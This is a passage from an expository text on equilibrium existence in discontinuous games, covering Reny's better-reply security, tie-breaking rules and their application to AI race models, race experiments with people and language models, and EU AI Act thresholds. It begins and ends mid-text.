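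In both games competitors can at least come as close as they like to an equilibrium, but this is not true of every game. Carmona (2003), in *On the Existence of Equilibria in Discontinuous Games*, constructs two quasiconcave games with no pure equilibrium, one payoff secure and the other reciprocally upper semicontinuous. In each of them, some player can gain at least a fixed amount by deviating from any pure profile.

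Better-reply security can hold even when reciprocal upper semicontinuity fails. Reny's survey illustrates this with an ordinary first-price auction. Two bidders each have a private value for an item, equally likely to be anything from 1 to 3. Each can bid any amount from 0 to 4. The higher bidder wins and pays their bid, and a coin toss breaks ties.

Suppose both bidders bid 1 when their value is above 2 and slightly less than 1 when it is lower. A bidder with a high value, 2.5 on average, beats a low-value rival and ties with a high-value one, so this bidder wins with probability ¾ and gains 1.5 on average from winning. A bidder with a low value, 1.5 on average, wins with probability ¼ and gains about 0.5. High and low values are equally likely, so each bidder's expected payoff is about ½ × (¾ × 1.5 + ¼ × 0.5), or 5/8.

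As the lower bid rises towards 1, these strategies approach one in which both bidders always bid 1. Every auction then ends in a tie, each bidder wins half the time, and each bidder's expected payoff is ½ × (½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5) = ½. Both payoffs fall because the small difference in bids had directed the item to a high-value bidder whenever there was one, while the coin toss sometimes gives it to a low-value bidder when the other has a high value.

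Either bidder can nevertheless secure more than 5/8 at the limit. A bidder who always bids 9/8 beats a rival who always bids 1 and gains 7/8 on average. If the rival changes strategy slightly but still bids below 9/8 with probability at least 6/7, the bidder expects at least 6/7 × 7/8 = 3/4. This calculation covers only one sequence of strategies, but Reny proved in 1999 that a large class of first-price auctions are better-reply secure. Equilibrium can still fail in other auctions with private information.

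### Why finitely many deviations are enough

Reny later showed that a weaker condition is enough for an equilibrium in mixed strategies, and the proof is short. A game has the finite better-reply property if, for every mixed profile that is not an equilibrium, each player has a finite list of strategies such that, at every nearby profile, at least one player gains by switching to a strategy on their list. The gain can differ between nearby profiles, and no player has to secure a fixed amount. A game with this property has a mixed-strategy equilibrium if its strategy sets are compact and its payoffs are bounded and measurable.

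The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose there is no equilibrium. Then every mixed profile has a neighbourhood in which some player always gains by switching to a strategy from a finite list.
2. The set of mixed profiles is compact, so finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover it. Pooling their lists gives each player one finite list, and at every mixed profile some player gains by switching to a strategy on their list.
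3. Consider the finite game in which each player may choose only from their pooled list. By Nash's theorem it has an equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies.
4. A mixture of mixed strategies is itself a mixed strategy, so this equilibrium is a mixed profile of the original game. No player gains there by switching to a strategy on their list, which contradicts step 2.

Step 4 depends on mixing because a finite game may have an equilibrium only in mixed strategies, and that equilibrium is not a pure profile of the original game. Reny's survey cites a counterexample showing that, in pure strategies, an unsecured better reply is not enough to guarantee an equilibrium. The game in the counterexample has no pure equilibrium, even though it is compact, convex and quasiconcave and, for every non-equilibrium profile, one deviation can be fixed for each player so that at every nearby profile some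 player gains by switching to theirs.

Other papers relax the security requirement. Reny's original condition requires a player to secure a payoff with one strategy throughout a neighbourhood. McLennan, Monteiro and Tourky (2011) allow finitely many strategies, each of which covers part of the neighbourhood. Barelli and Meneghel (2013) allow infinitely many, provided that the set of strategies in use varies with the opponents' choices in a closed way. The survey notes that their proof needs an additional assumption, for example that these sets are convex. Both papers also extend their conditions to payoffs that are not quasiconcave. Reny also objects to all conditions that compare secured amounts, because relabelling payoffs can make them fail even when it preserves every player's ranking of outcomes and therefore the pure equilibria. The survey therefore includes versions that depend only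 on rankings.

Under all these conditions, the set of non-equilibria is open, meaning that every profile close enough to a non-equilibrium is also a non-equilibrium. For better-reply security, suppose a sequence of equilibria approached a profile x that is not an equilibrium, with payoffs approaching v. Some player could secure more than their entry in v at x. The strategy that secures it would then be a profitable deviation from the equilibria far enough along the sequence, which is impossible. Under the weaker versions of security, at every profile near x, some player earns less than they could by deviating. By definition, the finite better-reply property also guarantees a profitable deviation at every nearby profile.

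It follows that the limit of a sequence of equilibria must itself be an equilibrium, which gives a quick way to recognise games that the conditions cannot cover. One such game is price competition with unequal costs and an even split. In Blume's equilibrium, A charges $4 and B draws a price at random from an interval of length h dollars that starts at $4. A earns 100(2 + t)(1 − t/h) by charging 4 + t. For any h up to 2 this is largest at t = 0, so every such interval gives an equilibrium. As h shrinks to zero, B's price approaches $4 and the equilibria approach the pair ($4, $4), which is not an equilibrium because A would undercut. The game has infinitely many equilibria, but none of these theorems can be used to prove that one exists, so failing the test is not evidence that a game has no equilibrium.

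Openness of the set of non-equilibria does not by itself establish existence either. In Sion's game, where player 1's best choice jumps as player 2's choice passes ½, no pure profile is an equilibrium, so the set of non-equilibria is the whole set of pure profiles, which is trivially open.

### A game that passes in pure strategies and has no equilibrium

Better-reply security is much harder to check in the mixed extension than in pure strategies, because it means considering every small change to a probability distribution. But a game that is better-reply secure in pure strategies may not have that property in its mixed extension, as Carmona shows with a game that Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published in 1957.

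Two players each pick a number from 0 to 1. Player 1 loses if player 2's number is higher by less than ½. They draw if the numbers are equal or if player 2's is higher by exactly ½. Otherwise player 1 wins. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so the game is zero-sum.

In pure strategies the game is payoff secure. Where player 1 is winning, a small change by player 2 does not affect the result. Where player 1 is drawing, picking 1 guarantees at least a draw against everything. Player 2 can pick a number ¼ above player 1's, or 1 if that would be too high. This secures a win unless player 1 has picked 1, in which case it secures a draw, the best player 2 can do. The payoffs add up to zero, so reciprocal upper semicontinuity holds too. They are not quasiconcave, so Reny's theorem does not guarantee a pure equilibrium, but one might expect a mixed one.

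There is none, as a direct calculation shows. If player 1 picks 0, ½ and 1 with equal probability, the expected payoff is at least ⅓. Against 0.3, for example, the three numbers give payoffs of −1, 1 and 1. Against ½ they give 0, 0 and 1, against 0.8 they give 1, −1 and 1, and against 1 they give 1, 0 and 0. Player 2 can hold player 1 to 3/7 by picking ¼, ½ and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Player 1's best replies, which each give 3/7, are then 0, any number strictly between ¼ and ½, and 1.

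Neither player can improve on these amounts. If player 1 picks a number below ½ with probability at most ⅓, player 2 can pick 1, and player 1 wins only with those numbers. If the probability is more than ⅓, player 2 can pick a number just below ½, and player 1 loses with probability greater than ⅓. Either way, player 1's expected payoff is no more than ⅓.

If player 2 picks 1 with probability at most 4/7, player 1 can pick 1, which never loses and wins with probability at least 3/7. If player 2 picks 1 with probability more than 4/7, player 1's best response depends on how often player 2 picks a number strictly between 0 and ½. When that probability is at most 1/7, player 1 can pick 0, which wins with probability above 4/7 and loses with probability at most 1/7. When it is more than 1/7, player 1 can pick a number just below ½, which wins with probability above 5/7 and loses with probability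 below 2/7. Player 1 can therefore get at least 3/7 in every case.

An equilibrium must therefore give player 1 at least 3/7, or player 1 would deviate, and at most 1/3, or player 2 would deviate. No payoff can meet both conditions, so no equilibrium exists. Because the two bounds are 2/21 apart, there is also no approximate equilibrium in which both players could gain only very little by deviating.

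Payoff security fails in the mixed extension. Suppose player 2 picks ½ with probability ⅓ and 1 with probability ⅔. By picking 0, player 1 draws against ½ and wins against 1, for an expected payoff of ⅔. If player 2 replaces ½ with a slightly lower number, that draw becomes a loss and the payoff falls to ⅓. Picking 1 would protect player 1 if player 2 played only the number near ½, but it only draws when player 2 picks 1. No strategy of player 1's, pure or mixed, secures more than ⅓ here.

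Paulo Monteiro and Frank Page (2007) found a test on pure strategies that avoids this problem. A game is uniformly payoff secure if, for every strategy of a player and every small tolerance, there is a single replacement strategy that does almost as well as the original against any choice the others make, and still does so after they change that choice slightly. A mixed equilibrium exists if the game is uniformly payoff secure, strategy sets are compact, payoffs are bounded and the sum of payoffs is upper semicontinuous.

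A modeller can check all this without considering any probability distributions. In price competition with equal costs, the replacement for a price above $2 is a slightly lower price, which costs the firm at most a few dollars against any rival. The replacement for a price of $2 or less is $2. In Sion and Wolfe's game, player 1 has no suitable replacement for 0. A replacement would have to beat numbers near 1, as 0 does, and avoid losing to numbers near ½. Only numbers below ½ can beat numbers near 1, and each of them loses to some numbers near ½.

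### Symmetric games and a correction

For games in which all players are in the same position, Reny's 1999 paper also has results that establish an equilibrium on the diagonal, the set of profiles at which everyone uses the same strategy. Researchers often want such an equilibrium because a single strategy describes it. *Corrigendum to “On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium”* (Ewerhart and Reny, 2022) corrects two errors in this part of the paper. The main theorem for pure strategies, its counterpart for mixed strategies and the main theorem on symmetric equilibria still hold.

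One error was in the definition of diagonal payoff security, a condition that helps to establish better-reply security on the diagonal. The printed version required a player to secure only the payoff from making the same choice x as everyone else. The correct version also covers the payoff from any other choice y while everyone else chooses x. In Ewerhart's counterexample, two players each pick a number from 0 to 1. A player who picks x gets x if the other's number is below ½ and 1 − x otherwise. If both pick x, each gets the smaller of x and 1 − x, which is never more than ½. Picking ½ always secures ½, so the game satisfies the printed definition. But it has no symmetric pure equilibrium, because the best reply is 1 to any number below ½ and 0 to any other. It fails the corrected definition because a player who picks 0 while the other picks ½ gets 1, but no choice secures more than ½ if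 the other's number might drop slightly below ½.

The other error concerned mixed strategies. Reny had assumed that the game is quasi-symmetric, which means that a player who chooses w while all the others choose z gets the same payoff whoever that player is. With three or more players, this assumption is too weak. When everyone uses the same mixed strategy, a player's opponents usually end up making different choices, and quasi-symmetry does not restrict the payoffs then. The correct assumption is that the mixed extension is quasi-symmetric. Fully symmetric payoffs guarantee this, as Reny notes in the survey.

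Several models of competition rely on these results. Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, study producers who design content for a platform that shows each user the item with the highest predicted value for them and breaks ties at random. Better content costs more to make. No pure equilibrium exists, because a tied producer gains by improving its content slightly and an untied producer with an audience gains by cutting its costs slightly. To prove that a symmetric mixed equilibrium exists, Jagadeesan and colleagues cite the corollary whose assumption the corrigendum changed. Their result still holds because the producers' payoffs are fully symmetric and the proof establishes better-reply security on the diagonal directly, without the faulty definition.

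Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin (2026), in *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity*, generalise that setting to contests with a prize for each rank. They cite the same corollary and, as an alternative, the main symmetric theorem. The correction does not affect their result either, since the contestants have identical costs, the prizes depend only on rank, and the argument again relies on better-reply security on the diagonal.

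In *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer 2026), each player chooses a probability distribution over performance and incurs a cost that can depend on the distribution's shape. This model covers research races in which firms choose how risky their projects are. Whitmeyer treats each distribution as a pure strategy and applies the main symmetric theorem, which the corrigendum leaves intact.

Whitmeyer's proof shows why ties cause little trouble on the diagonal, where everyone uses the same strategy. Each player there expects an equal share of the total prize, so payoffs do not jump as the common strategy changes. If a profile on the diagonal is not an equilibrium, some player has a profitable deviation. Adding a small random amount to the deviator's performance removes the atoms from the deviation and barely reduces the deviator's payoff. Exact ties with the others then have probability zero,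 and the deviation stays profitable when the others' common strategy shifts a little.

### How the two frameworks meet

Carmona and Podczeck proved that Simon and Zame's theorem cannot, in general, be derived from Reny's by choosing a tie-breaking rule under which the game passes Reny's test. Some games meet all of Simon and Zame's assumptions, yet no permitted rule gives a mixed extension that is better-reply secure, or even one that meets Barelli and Meneghel's weaker condition. Simon and Zame's theorem cannot replace Reny's either, because the equilibrium it provides may require a different rule from the one in force.

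Bich and Laraki found a connection by weakening the idea of equilibrium. They define a Reny solution as a profile x together with a list of payoffs v, where v is a limit of the payoffs at profiles approaching x and no player can secure more at x than their entry in v. A game is better-reply secure exactly when the profile in every Reny solution is a Nash equilibrium. Every compact, quasiconcave game has a Reny solution. If such a game had none, it would be better-reply secure, so by Reny's theorem it would have a Nash equilibrium. But a Nash equilibrium together with its payoffs is always a Reny solution, which is a contradiction.

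Every Reny solution in pure strategies is also an equilibrium under some sharing rule, and every approximate equilibrium is a Reny solution. Suppose two firms with unequal costs compete on price, and tied customers are split evenly. Both firms charging $4, with payoffs of $200 for firm A and zero for its rival, meets all three definitions. A can get within a few cents of $200 by charging just under $4, neither firm can secure more than its payoff, and the prices become an exact equilibrium if every tied customer goes to A.

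The requirement about securing payoffs excludes some of the solutions that made endogenous rules look suspect. In Stinchcombe's example, Simon and Zame's method allows a solution in which the player picks 1 and gets 1. That is not a Reny solution, because the player can secure 2 by picking 0.

For mixed strategies the relationship is looser, but some solution is always of both kinds if strategy sets are compact metric spaces and payoffs are bounded and measurable. Bich and Laraki restrict each player to a finite set of mixed strategies, take a Nash equilibrium of the restricted game, and let the finite sets grow so that every mixed strategy is eventually included. Any limit of these equilibria and their payoffs is both a Reny solution and an equilibrium under some sharing rule in Simon and Zame's sense. If the mixed extension is better-reply secure, the limit is also a Nash equilibrium under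 the original rule.

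## The view that ties should be removed by noise or by finite choices

Simon, Zame and Reny all accept that payoffs jump at a tie. Many modellers of AI competition instead change the model to remove the jump, which they think comes from unrealistically assuming perfect control and infinitely many choices. A developer decides how much to spend on chips and researchers, but chance also affects how capable its AI is, so a slightly larger budget makes winning slightly more likely rather than turning a certain loss into a certain win. Real choices are also finite, since prices come in whole cents, companies buy whole chips, and governments choose among a few policies.

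### Noise and the logistic curve

A common way to add noise is to replace "the more capable developer wins" with a logistic curve. A developer with a lead of d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d/σ)), where σ measures the uncertainty. An exact tie gives each developer a probability of one half, and a negative d means that the developer is behind. The value of a small lead depends on σ. With d = 0.01, the probability of winning is:

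- 50.25% if σ = 1
- 52.5% if σ = 0.1
- 99.995% if σ = 0.001

The curve is continuous for every σ above zero, although it climbs very steeply near a tie when σ is small. Glicksberg's theorem therefore guarantees a mixed equilibrium if the rest of the model meets the theorem's conditions.

There may still be no equilibrium in pure strategies. Suppose two developers compete for a contract worth $100 million. Each spends up to $100 million, and the loser doesn't get its money back. The lead d is the difference in spending, in millions. At a tie, the curve's slope is 1/(4σ), so an extra million of spending is worth about $25/σ million, which is no more than it costs if σ is 25 or more. The curve is steepest at a tie, so a larger increase isn't worth its cost either, and both developers spending nothing is an equilibrium.

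If σ is below 25, there is no pure equilibrium. When both developers spend the same amount, and it is less than $100 million, each gains by spending a little more. When both spend the full $100 million, each expects to lose $50 million and would do better to spend nothing. When they spend different amounts, the leader's last dollar must be worth spending, or the leader would cut back. Because the curve is symmetric, an extra dollar is worth just as much to the developer behind, and each further dollar is worth more as the gap closes. The developer behind therefore gains by spending more.

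With σ = 10, for example, a developer's best reply to a rival that spends nothing is to spend about $21 million, which wins with probability 89%. The rival's best reply is then about $41 million. The two keep outspending each other until a further increase would cost more than it brings in. One then cuts its spending to zero, the other cuts to $21 million, and the cycle starts again.

### Compute prices and a moratorium

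*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), an early study of how the price of compute affects safety, uses a similar function. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Its probability of winning is its performance divided by the total performance of all developers. For two developers, this is the logistic formula with σ = 1 and d equal to the difference between the logarithms of their performance.

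In one of their main cases, performance grows with the square root of compute, and there is enough noise that a small lead in compute adds little to the chance of winning. If two developers are equally efficient, one that puts 10% more compute into performance than the other wins with probability 51.2%, and one that puts in twice as much wins with probability 58.6%.

The winner gets 1 if there is no disaster, while a disaster imposes a cost on every developer. Jensen and colleagues found equilibria by computer, repeatedly replacing each developer's plan with its best reply until the plans stopped changing. They report that:

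- If the developers are identical, dearer compute makes a disaster less likely only when safety falls fast enough as performance rises. In that case, doubling the compute for both purposes makes a system less safe.
- A large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster as unlikely as one likes, because its rivals can't keep up and it can afford to be careful. A smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely.
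- When safety and performance conflict strongly, subsidising the more productive developer is better for safety than subsidising its rival.
- If only the winner can cause a disaster and the developers disagree enough about how hard safety is, it is better to subsidise the one that thinks it harder.

They found these patterns across the parameter values they tried but did not prove them in general. They also note that mixed or multiple equilibria are rare in their model unless payoffs jump.

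A ratio of this kind still has one jump, at the point where nobody invests in performance and the ratio is zero divided by zero. Any investment, however small, is certain to win against a rival that invests nothing, so there is no best reply to that rival. *Continuous Behavioural Function Equilibria and Approximation Schemes in Bayesian Games* (2017) deals with the same problem in another contest by requiring a small minimum effort.

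In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use the logistic curve to ask whether a state could gain from a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at almost all economically relevant work. Two states each choose to pause or race. A state that races adds 0.15 to its lead over one that pauses, but if it wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and both states lose C in a catastrophe. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage.

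In their formulas, whether states pause or race depends heavily on σ. Suppose two states are equally capable and the winner takes everything, so that W = 1. If σ = 0.1, racing against a state that pauses raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82%. A mutual pause is then an equilibrium if C is at least 1.59, and a mutual race is an equilibrium if C is at most 8.86. If σ = 0.2, racing raises the chance of winning only to 68%, and the two thresholds fall to 0.76 and 2.16. Roussel and colleagues therefore conclude that some uncertainty widens the range in which pausing is rational.

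They distinguish four situations. Both states race when C is low and pause when it is high enough. In between, either outcome can be an equilibrium if the states are close in capability, so the result depends on trust. If one state is far ahead, the leader may pause while the other races. With σ = 0.1 and a lead of 0.3, the trailing state wins 5% of the time if both pause and 18% if it races alone. It races unless C is at least 3.93, whereas the leader prefers to pause at any positive C.

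Each state has only two options, so Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in this model even without noise. The noise affects only which outcomes are equilibria. Roussel and colleagues chose two options because they think governments really decide between pausing and racing, which is the second argument for removing the jump.

### Finite choices

A finite game has a mixed equilibrium under every tie-breaking rule, but the rule can determine whether it also has a pure one. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example from AI. Companies offer models that predict something about each user, and users choose a company whose prediction is right for them. If several companies do equally well for a user, the user picks one of them at random. With finitely many types of user, this game always has a pure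 equilibrium.

The result changes if tied users favour the company with the better reputation. Suppose two companies can't tell users apart, and the right answer is "yes" for 60% of users and "no" for 40%. If both companies give the same answer, every user is tied. Otherwise, each company gets the users it answers correctly.

If the two companies are equally well known, both answer "yes" and get half the market each, since switching to "no" would bring only 40%. Now suppose that 70% of tied users choose the better-known company. That company always wants to give the same answer as its rival, because 70% is more than it can get by differing. The lesser-known company always wants to differ, because even "no" brings it 40% instead of 30%, so no pair of fixed answers is an equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium, the better-known company answers "yes" with probability ¾ and the other with probability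 ¼. Their expected market shares are 62.5% and 37.5%.

*A note on contests with a constrained choice set of effort* (2018) shows that when contestants can choose only certain levels of effort, a small change in those levels can greatly change their equilibrium effort. A modeller who replaces a continuous budget with "low" and "high" therefore needs a reason for the particular levels chosen.

### The race experiments of 2026

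In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants play a race as companies developing a technology. In every round, each player had two choices, Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. A round paid each player 1 if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

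The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average length was nine rounds. The player further ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players got 50 each. Winners and tied players could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was p times the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, where p, the maximum risk, was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

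Of 471 people recruited, 340 completed the experiment. After the first round, they chose Unsafe 64% of the time when p was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. The data did not support either of the predictions Fernández Domingos and Han had made in advance, that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60% and that attitudes to risk would predict their choices.

In further analysis, people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The evidence for an effect of falling behind, the subject of the paper's title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe next, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

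In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same race. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 22% and 33% of the time, compared with 56% for people. Most of the models kept to a few patterns of play, while people varied much more.

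In races of three, four and five players, where tied leaders shared the prize, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 84% and 87% of the time. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of competitors grew.

It is doubtful whether these choices reflect strategic calculation. Pham and colleagues tested a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, with questions about the race. It answered correctly 97% of the time on the rules, but only 22% of the time on the effect of a move and 17% on an expected payoff. In models whose prompts described the company executive's willingness to take risks, changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

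### What tied companies receive

The experiment's choices are finite, but its tie-breaking rule still affects the equilibria. The simplest version of the game has two strategies, always Safe and always Unsafe. Two always-safe companies tie. The game lasts nine rounds on average, so each earns 9 from the rounds and 50 from the prize, or 59 in total. A company that switches to always Unsafe wins outright. It earns 9 × 2.4 = 21.6 from the rounds and 100 from the prize, and keeps this total with probability 1 − p, so its expected payoff is 121.6(1 − p).

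Mutual safety is an equilibrium if 59 is at least 121.6(1 − p), which means that p is at least 1 − 59/121.6, or 0.515. Fernández Domingos and Han derive this threshold for the 50/50 split, and the same calculation works for other tie rules. If tied companies received no prize, each safe company would earn 9, and the threshold would rise to 0.926. If each received the full prize, each would earn 109, and the threshold would fall to 0.104.

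The rule also affects mutual unsafe play, because two always-unsafe companies tie as well. Under the 50/50 split each expects (50 + 18)(1 − p), while a company that switches to always Safe loses the race and earns 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. Assuming that tied companies face the setback under every rule, the results are:

| Each tied company receives | Mutual safety is an equilibrium if | Mutual unsafe play is an equilibrium if |
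|---|---|---|
| No prize | p ≥ 0.926 | p ≤ 0.700 |
| Half the prize | p ≥ 0.515 | p ≤ 0.921 |
| The full prize | p ≥ 0.104 | p ≤ 0.954 |

When the maximum risk is 90% and tied companies split the prize 50/50, it is an equilibrium for both to play Safe and also for both to play Unsafe. If there is no prize for a tie, the only pure equilibria have one company playing Safe and the other playing Unsafe, because each wants to avoid a tie.

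The threshold of 0.515 applies only when companies must choose one action for the whole race. Fernández Domingos and Han also allow two strategies that copy the opponent's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Against an always-safe company, a company that uses the second strategy plays Unsafe once, finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize, as a one-cent price cut takes the whole market in Bertrand's model. Its expected payoff, averaged over the possible lengths of the race, is about 110.4 − 14.4p. Even when p is 90%, this is about 97, well above 59, so always playing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels.

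If each tied company received the full prize, this strategy would no longer beat a safe tie at the two higher risk levels. It would yield about 102 when p is 60% and 97 when p is 90%, compared with 109 from a safe tie. Two always-safe companies would then be in equilibrium even with the copying strategies available.

### What happens as the noise or the steps shrink

The main objection to removing ties is that the problem returns when the noise is small or the choices are closely spaced. To find out whether the prediction depends on the exact amount of noise or size of the steps, a modeller has to look at the limit as these shrink to zero, where ties and jumps reappear.

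Sometimes shrinking the steps between finite choices to zero causes no difficulty. Suppose that the two developers competing for the $100 million contract can spend only multiples of $10 million, that the higher spender wins and that a coin toss breaks ties. In one equilibrium, each developer chooses each of the ten amounts from 0 to $90 million with probability one tenth, and expects a profit of $5 million whichever it spends. With steps of $1 million, the expected profit is $500,000. In the limit, each spends a random amount between 0 and $100 million and expects no profit, and the probability of a tie is zero. *Discrete Two Player All-Pay Auction with Complete Information* (2023), which describes every equilibrium of such contests, also finds similarities between the stepped and continuous versions.

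If ties remain likely in the limit, the form of the noise affects how they are broken. The logistic curve gives two equal competitors a probability of one half each, however small σ is, so a coin toss still decides ties in the limit. Other curves have different limits. Jagadeesan and colleagues also derive their reputation rule from noisy choices, in which each company has a weight. As the noise vanishes, users for whom companies tie divide among them in proportion to these weights.

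The same change would affect the moratorium model. With equally capable states, W = 1 and σ close to zero, a mutual pause under the logistic curve requires C to be at least 2.33. If the noise instead gave one state a 70% chance of winning when both pause, the other, with a 30% chance, would pause only if C were at least 3.67. Under both curves, a state with a clear lead is almost certain to win. The curves differ only when the states are almost level, so a modeller who chooses a curve also chooses a tie-breaking rule.

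The competitors' own choices can also affect the limit. Under the logistic curve, a lead of 2σ wins with probability 88%. If one competitor keeps a lead of 2σ in equilibrium as σ shrinks, its lead shrinks to zero but its probability of winning stays at 88%. The two are exactly level in the limit, but a coin toss would give the wrong payoffs, because the right rule gives that competitor the win with probability 88%. Simon and Zame's solution describes a rule of this kind, taken from the limit of games without the jump.

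## Do AI developers' payoffs jump at ties, and who sets the rule?

A modeller can fix a tie-breaking rule in advance, let the rule be part of the solution, or use a model without ties. Choosing between these requires knowing where developers' payoffs jump and who decides what happens at an exact tie. A legal text may specify the outcome, or an official, a customer or one of the players may choose it. If payoffs change continuously as one developer draws level with another, ties need no special treatment, because Glicksberg's theorem already gives a mixed equilibrium.

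### A compute threshold in EU law

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Act already applies in part and takes full effect in 2028. A model can fall into this category because of its tested capabilities or because the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates it. According to the Commission's *Article 51* page, the Act also presumes that a model is highly capable when its training compute is "greater than" 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations.

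The presumption therefore does not apply to a model trained with exactly 10²⁵ operations. The threshold is the "more than K" version that the single firm faced earlier, so the developer's payoff is upper semicontinuous.

Crossing the threshold is costly. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. But the jump in expected cost at the threshold is smaller than the full cost of the duties, because the Commission has discretion to designate a model just below the threshold or accept that one just above it is not highly capable. Suppose the duties cost €10 million and end up applying to 20% of models just below the threshold and 90% of those just above. The expected cost then jumps by €7 million, from €2 million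 to €9 million.

The threshold stays at 10²⁵ whatever other developers do, so this jump is not a tie between competitors, and existence is easy to establish. If the threshold causes the only jump in a model, no developer's payoff is suddenly lower at a point than at the points approaching it, and a small change by a rival changes that payoff only slightly. Every choice can then serve as its own replacement in Monteiro and Page's test, and a mixed equilibrium exists as long as the strategy sets are compact and the payoffs bounded.

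The threshold is a proxy for a comparison that does involve rivals. The European Commission says it is meant to capture models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones so far. Under that test, a developer that catches up with the leader takes on the leader's duties, so its payoff may drop at the tie. The threshold has become a less accurate proxy. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code say they had 5 to 15 developers in mind, and they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10²⁵ within a few years. Developers competing for the lead would all be well above the threshold, so it would not affect their choices.

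### Duties that depend on another model

The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the Act. The European Commission notes that the code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

The chapter reduces a developer's duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A model qualifies only if its scores on quick tests of general and dangerous capabilities are all "lower than or equal to" the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm, and know of no difference that would materially raise the risk.

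A model with equal scores can therefore qualify. If it does, its developer does not have to get independent outside evaluations before release or give outside testers free access afterwards, which can save money and time. Under the code, 20 business days is an appropriate minimum for most evaluations, so a developer that would otherwise have to wait for outside evaluators could release its model about four weeks sooner.

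The developer makes the comparison itself and justifies it in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer may disregard a minor increase in capability that does not materially raise the risk, so a model that scores slightly higher than the reference model can still qualify. But the developer must leave a safety margin for measurement errors and for anything it does not know about the reference model, so a model with equal scores may fail to qualify.

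Since an early release is valuable, it matters who makes this judgement inside the company. One way to satisfy the code is to put risk assessment under an executive who is not also responsible for research or products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concentrates on this division because the Commission sees the greatest need for clarification there.

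However, the reference model will rarely be a competitor's, because the developer needs enough information about that model's design, capabilities and safeguards. The code presumes the developer has enough only if it built the model or has everything needed for a full risk assessment, including the parameters. Companies seldom share that much with a rival. The comparison is usually between a developer's new model and its own older one, so a rival cannot create or break the tie.

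The code's security commitment does depend on how a model compares with competitors' models. Developers must protect their models against theft, but a model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to" those of at least one open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). A model that equals the best open-weight model is not exempt.

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 80 on a capability index. A closed developer earns €1 million for each point its model scores, and the required security costs €20 million. The developer makes €79.9 million with a score of 79.9, €60 million with a score of 80, and €70 million with a score of 90, the top of the scale. Like the single firm under the "K or more" rule, it has no best choice. If the exemption also covered models that equal the best open-weight model, 80 would be the best choice.

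In this case a rival sets the threshold. If the open-weight developer raises its score to 81, the closed developer will want to raise its own to just under 81. Reciprocal upper semicontinuity fails at the tie, because the closed developer's profit drops by almost €20 million and nobody gains. If 80 is the open-weight developer's only best choice whatever its rival does, the game has no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies.

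The real jump is probably smaller and less sharp. A company that fears theft would pay for much of the protection anyway. The commitment also doesn't specify a test, a margin of error or a way to rank two models when one is better at programming and the other at biology. The exemption is irrelevant to a developer that is well ahead of every open-weight model.

Some other duties depend on rivals, but not on being exactly equal to them. A serious incident involving a "similar model" can oblige a developer to revise its own risk report, so a rival's accident may create work for developers close to it in capability. The code also requires state-of-the-art evaluations, so a rival that invents a better test can raise the standard for everyone.

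How similar two models must be, and how far a developer may lag behind the state of the art, are matters of judgement. If developers cannot predict exactly where the AI Office will set these limits, the probability of a breach rises gradually as a developer falls behind. This uncertainty smooths the payoff, just as uncertainty about capability does in the logistic model.

### When safety pays through prices

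In many race models the whole reward goes to the developer that ranks first, but commercial markets need not work that way. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a single provider that sells access to its AI model to several firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for customers. The provider decides how much safety data to collect, then bargains with each firm over an access fee. Each firm can collect more data of its own before deciding how much to produce. Accidents cost the firms money, so they are willing to pay more for a safer model.

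A firm's cost per unit of output is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β,

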